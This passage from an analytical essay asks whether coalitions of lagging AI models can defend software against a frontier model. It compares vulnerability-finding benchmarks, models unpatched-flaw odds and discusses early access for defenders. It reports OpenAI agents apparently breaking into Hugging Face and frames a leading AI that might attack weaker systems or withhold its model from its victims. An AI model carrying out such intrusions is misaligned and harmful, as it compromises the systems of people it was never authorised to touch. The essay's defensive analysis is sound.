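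Results on single benchmarks are more mixed. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages. GLM-5.3 did much better on the same benchmark a few weeks later. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

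Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had its model before the announcement, and the real lag was six months if training ended in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so its score may overstate its general ability.

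A model can complete some tasks in a test where models a few months older complete none. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. The result doesn't show whether more copies of the older models would have succeeded.

### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described several flaws that the model had found in widely used software, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE, a company that builds AI security tools, soon replied that much weaker models could recognise the same flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company gave eight small or cheap models the faulty part of FreeBSD's code. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time, found the flaw. Only one of the eight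 fully worked out a subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and another classed the code there as safe.

These models did not have to search for the flaw, because AISLE gave them the function that contained it and explained how outside data reached that function. Some of its questions also included hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this criticism, and a reader in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do unaided.

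The test also produced many false alarms. At another critic's suggestion, AISLE showed six of the models the FreeBSD function before and after the fix, running each model three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired one. If one function in a thousand has a flaw and a model raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the others, only about one alarm in 670 would be real. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right in every run on both versions, so not all small models have this problem.

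AISLE then tried a search without hints. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends every file of a project to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws and checks each suspected flaw several times. The program went through about 35,000 FreeBSD files, or 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. All the experiments, run over one weekend, cost less than $100.

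Hundreds of suspected flaws passed the program's own checks. The company examined the 30 to 40 that the program ranked highest and says that "a number" were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another that appears to be 26 years old. A very weak model therefore found real flaws. But Fort doesn't say how many of the flaws his team examined were real, and he doesn't claim that the hundreds of others were, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

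Fort also tested the program on known flaws. Across six models, it found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. The second figure does not include false alarms about anything else in the file. AISLE's full product had found flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The simple program reliably detected only a handful of these, and no model detected some of the others.

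clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent test that came closer to a real search. It ran AISLE's program with two open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card, searching the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. Both runs missed the flaw. When clearbluejar repeated the search on the faulty file, one model found the flaw in all 17 runs, and the other model's finding passed the program's checks in 11 of 14. The original misses were therefore mostly bad luck, and running many copies can overcome that kind of failure.

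More runs did not reduce the false alarms. One of the original runs ended with 30 suspected flaws. clearbluejar read them all and found one real defect, which was not the famous one. At the same density, a scan of all 7.5 million lines would produce more than 11,000 reports, far more than people could check. An added step, in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, cut the 30 reports to five. In a separate check, this step kept the report of the famous flaw five times out of five. A better test is to try to trigger a suspected flaw in a test copy of the software and see whether the program crashes, as Anthropic's setup for Mythos does.

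### Eight models on the same program

Hacktron, another company that sells AI security testing, compared eight models that all had to find the flaws themselves. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini counted how many of 15 known flaws each model found in Fider, an open-source program for collecting customer feedback. The models could read the code and write test scripts but had no internet access. Fider's developers had published the fixes after the models' stated training cutoffs, so the models should not have seen the answers. In the table, serious flaws are those Hacktron rated high or critical.

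| Model | Open-weight | Flaws found, of 15 | Serious flaws found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | Yes | 3 | 2 |

This is stronger evidence than AISLE's first test that many lagging systems can counter a frontier one, because nobody told the models where to look. Two open-weight models found more flaws than Claude Opus 4.8. Pedhapati and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding tool, where it found only 7 flaws, four fewer than in Hacktron's software. That difference is larger than the three-flaw gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. However, Hacktron sells the software, and it does not report how many false alarms any model raised.

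All four open-weight models missed a critical flaw that let an outsider take over accounts without logging in. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it. Even if the open-weight models had pooled their findings, GPT-5.5 could still have used that flaw.

Pooling models helps when they miss different things. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.1 each tried to break into ten practice systems. When the better result on each system was counted, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7 with twice the token budget. A large group of lagging AI systems can easily supply that budget, and they don't need to vote on which result to use because it is clear when a break-in has succeeded.

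### Hugging Face in July 2026

METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The company used GLM-5.2 because closed commercial tools restricted work on the attack logs, so its choice reflects access more than the model's strength. Pedhapati and colleagues give a similar reason for testing open-weight models. They suspect that hidden restrictions make some closed models perform worse on security work, and they offer this as one possible explanation for Opus 4.8's poor score. A defender's lag therefore depends on the best model it can use for security work, which may be further behind the frontier than the best model on sale.

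In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics as quickly as criminal groups, which can do so in a week.

Delangue's claim overstates what happened, because GLM-5.2 only helped explain a break-in that had already succeeded. There is no evidence that it blocked an agent or that a stronger model would have done the same work worse. The case does show that a model some months behind can be useful against a frontier model's agents when the task is reading records, a task that many copies can share.

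### How many flaws the many can afford to miss

Suppose the many's software has 50 flaws. The many find and fix each one with probability 0.95, and the leader finds each one with probability 0.5. The leader can use a flaw only if it finds it and the many have missed it. If the searches are independent, the chance that the leader finds no open flaw is

(1 − 0.5 × 0.05)⁵⁰ = 28%.

The lagging systems have fixed 95 percent of their flaws but would probably still lose, because an average of 2.5 flaws remain open and the frontier system needs only one to win.

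Independence is a strong assumption here. Searches with the same overall success rates can give very different results, depending on how likely the frontier system is to find the flaws that the lagging systems missed.

| Flaws the many fix | Leader finds 10% of the missed flaws | Leader finds 50% | Leader finds 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 78% | 28% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
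| 99.9% | Over 99% | 98% | 95% |

The table gives the chance that the leader finds no way in. The left-hand column applies if the same flaws are hard for everyone to find, in which case the many are fairly safe. The right-hand column applies if the leader's model finds exactly the flaws that theirs overlook, and their chance of keeping the leader out then falls from 28 to 8 percent.

Repeated searches move the lagging models towards the right of the table. A model that finds a flaw in two runs out of three finds it at least once in three runs 96 percent of the time. After dozens of runs, the flaws that remain will mostly be ones that no lagging model can find, so the result depends on how well the leader finds those. Hacktron's figures allow a rough check. GPT-5.5 found 11 of the 15 flaws and DeepSeek V4 found 8, so GPT-5.5 must have found at least three of the seven that DeepSeek V4 missed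 and may have found all seven, or between 43 and 100 percent. This range comes from one run of each model on one small program, but it does not support the hopeful left-hand column.

Larger computer systems are harder to defend because they have more flaws. If a system has 50 flaws and the frontier AI finds half of those the lagging AIs miss, the lagging AIs need to fix 97.2 percent of the flaws for an even chance of keeping the frontier AI out. With 500 flaws, they need to fix 99.7 percent.

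However, an attacker often needs more than one flaw. A browser, for example, keeps web pages apart from the rest of the computer, so an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get through. If the leader needs two open flaws instead of one, the many's chance in the original example rises from 28 to 64 percent, and if it needs three, to 87 percent. These figures assume that any two or three flaws can be combined, which favours the attacker. The many may therefore do better to add layers of protection than to search again with the same models.

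### What defenders have and attackers lack

The owner of a program can search it for vulnerabilities before releasing it, while an attacker has to wait for the release. The owner also has the source code, and can switch machines off or disconnect them from the network. When one search finds a flaw, the fix protects everyone who installs it, so a thousand members of a coalition can each search a small part of the software they all use. Some of these advantages don't always hold. Much important software is open source, for instance, so the frontier system can read the code too.

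Defenders can fix flaws quickly with a strong model. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after it received access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering their reports, in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A coalition of lagging systems could copy the techniques, but Mozilla was using the leader's model, so its success is not evidence that last year's models would have found as much.

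Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Software companies had long thought it impossible to remove every exploitable flaw, so they aimed to make attacks too expensive for most attackers. The number of flaws fixed in Firefox doesn't show how close it is to having none, because nobody knows how many remain. It would be more convincing if better models searched for months and found almost nothing.

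A security fix protects users only once they install it, and until then it can help attackers by showing where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. If an open-weight model can do this, the leading system can too. Keeping the source code secret is only a partial defence, since Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built complete exploits from 8 of 21 Windows fixes without seeing the source code.

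This weakens the many's plan to share their fixes. They would all have to install each fix before announcing it, and a thousand organisations are unlikely to keep it secret for long. Even if each has a 99.9 percent chance of installing a fix in time, the chance that all thousand do so is only 37 percent. The leader can choose the slowest member and attack it alone, so the many lose the numerical advantage that Lanchester's square law describes. However, losing one member need not endanger the rest unless the members trust one another's machines.

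In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that AI has made it possible to find and fix flaws across the whole industry, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the fixes onto people's machines. More copies of a model can write and test fixes, but they can't make a hospital shut down its equipment for an update. Part of patching is therefore serial, and the lagging systems' extra compute does not shorten it.

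### Early access for defenders

A leader can help defenders by letting them use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this gave defenders a head start, but that comparable models have now arrived. The two announcements were about four months apart. jyn points out that Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn against open-weight rivals, but agrees with the warning. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but planned to delay the release of the weights by only two weeks, according to Axios.

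Defenders benefit from the lag when they get early access to the best closed model. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which these defenders can act before others have similar abilities. Defenders who otherwise rely on lagging systems gain more than a few extra discoveries, because they can search for vulnerabilities with the same model that might later attack them.

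In the example with 50 flaws, suppose the many also search with the leader's model, which finds half of the flaws they had missed. If luck determines which flaws the model finds in each search, the share of flaws still open falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the chance that the leader later finds no way in rises from 28 to 53 percent. If the model finds the same flaws every time, the many will have fixed everything it can find, and that chance rises to 100 percent. Clearbluejar's repeated runs suggest that both cases occur, since one model found the flaw every time and the other only most of the time. In both cases, the benefit depends on the many installing the fixes before the leader attacks.

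All of this requires the leader's consent. A leader that planned to attack would withhold its best model from its victims or offer them only a weaker version. It could also end access at any time, choose which defenders get it, or restrict what the model will do for them, as Hugging Face found with commercial tools. The runner-up could give defenders early access to its own model instead, but they would be preparing for a weaker attacker than the one they face.

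If the leader has let groups with lagging systems use its frontier system to find and fix flaws in their software, the fixes they installed keep working after it ends their access. This makes a later attack by the leader harder, at least on old software. But new software brings new flaws, and these groups would have to look for those with their own models.
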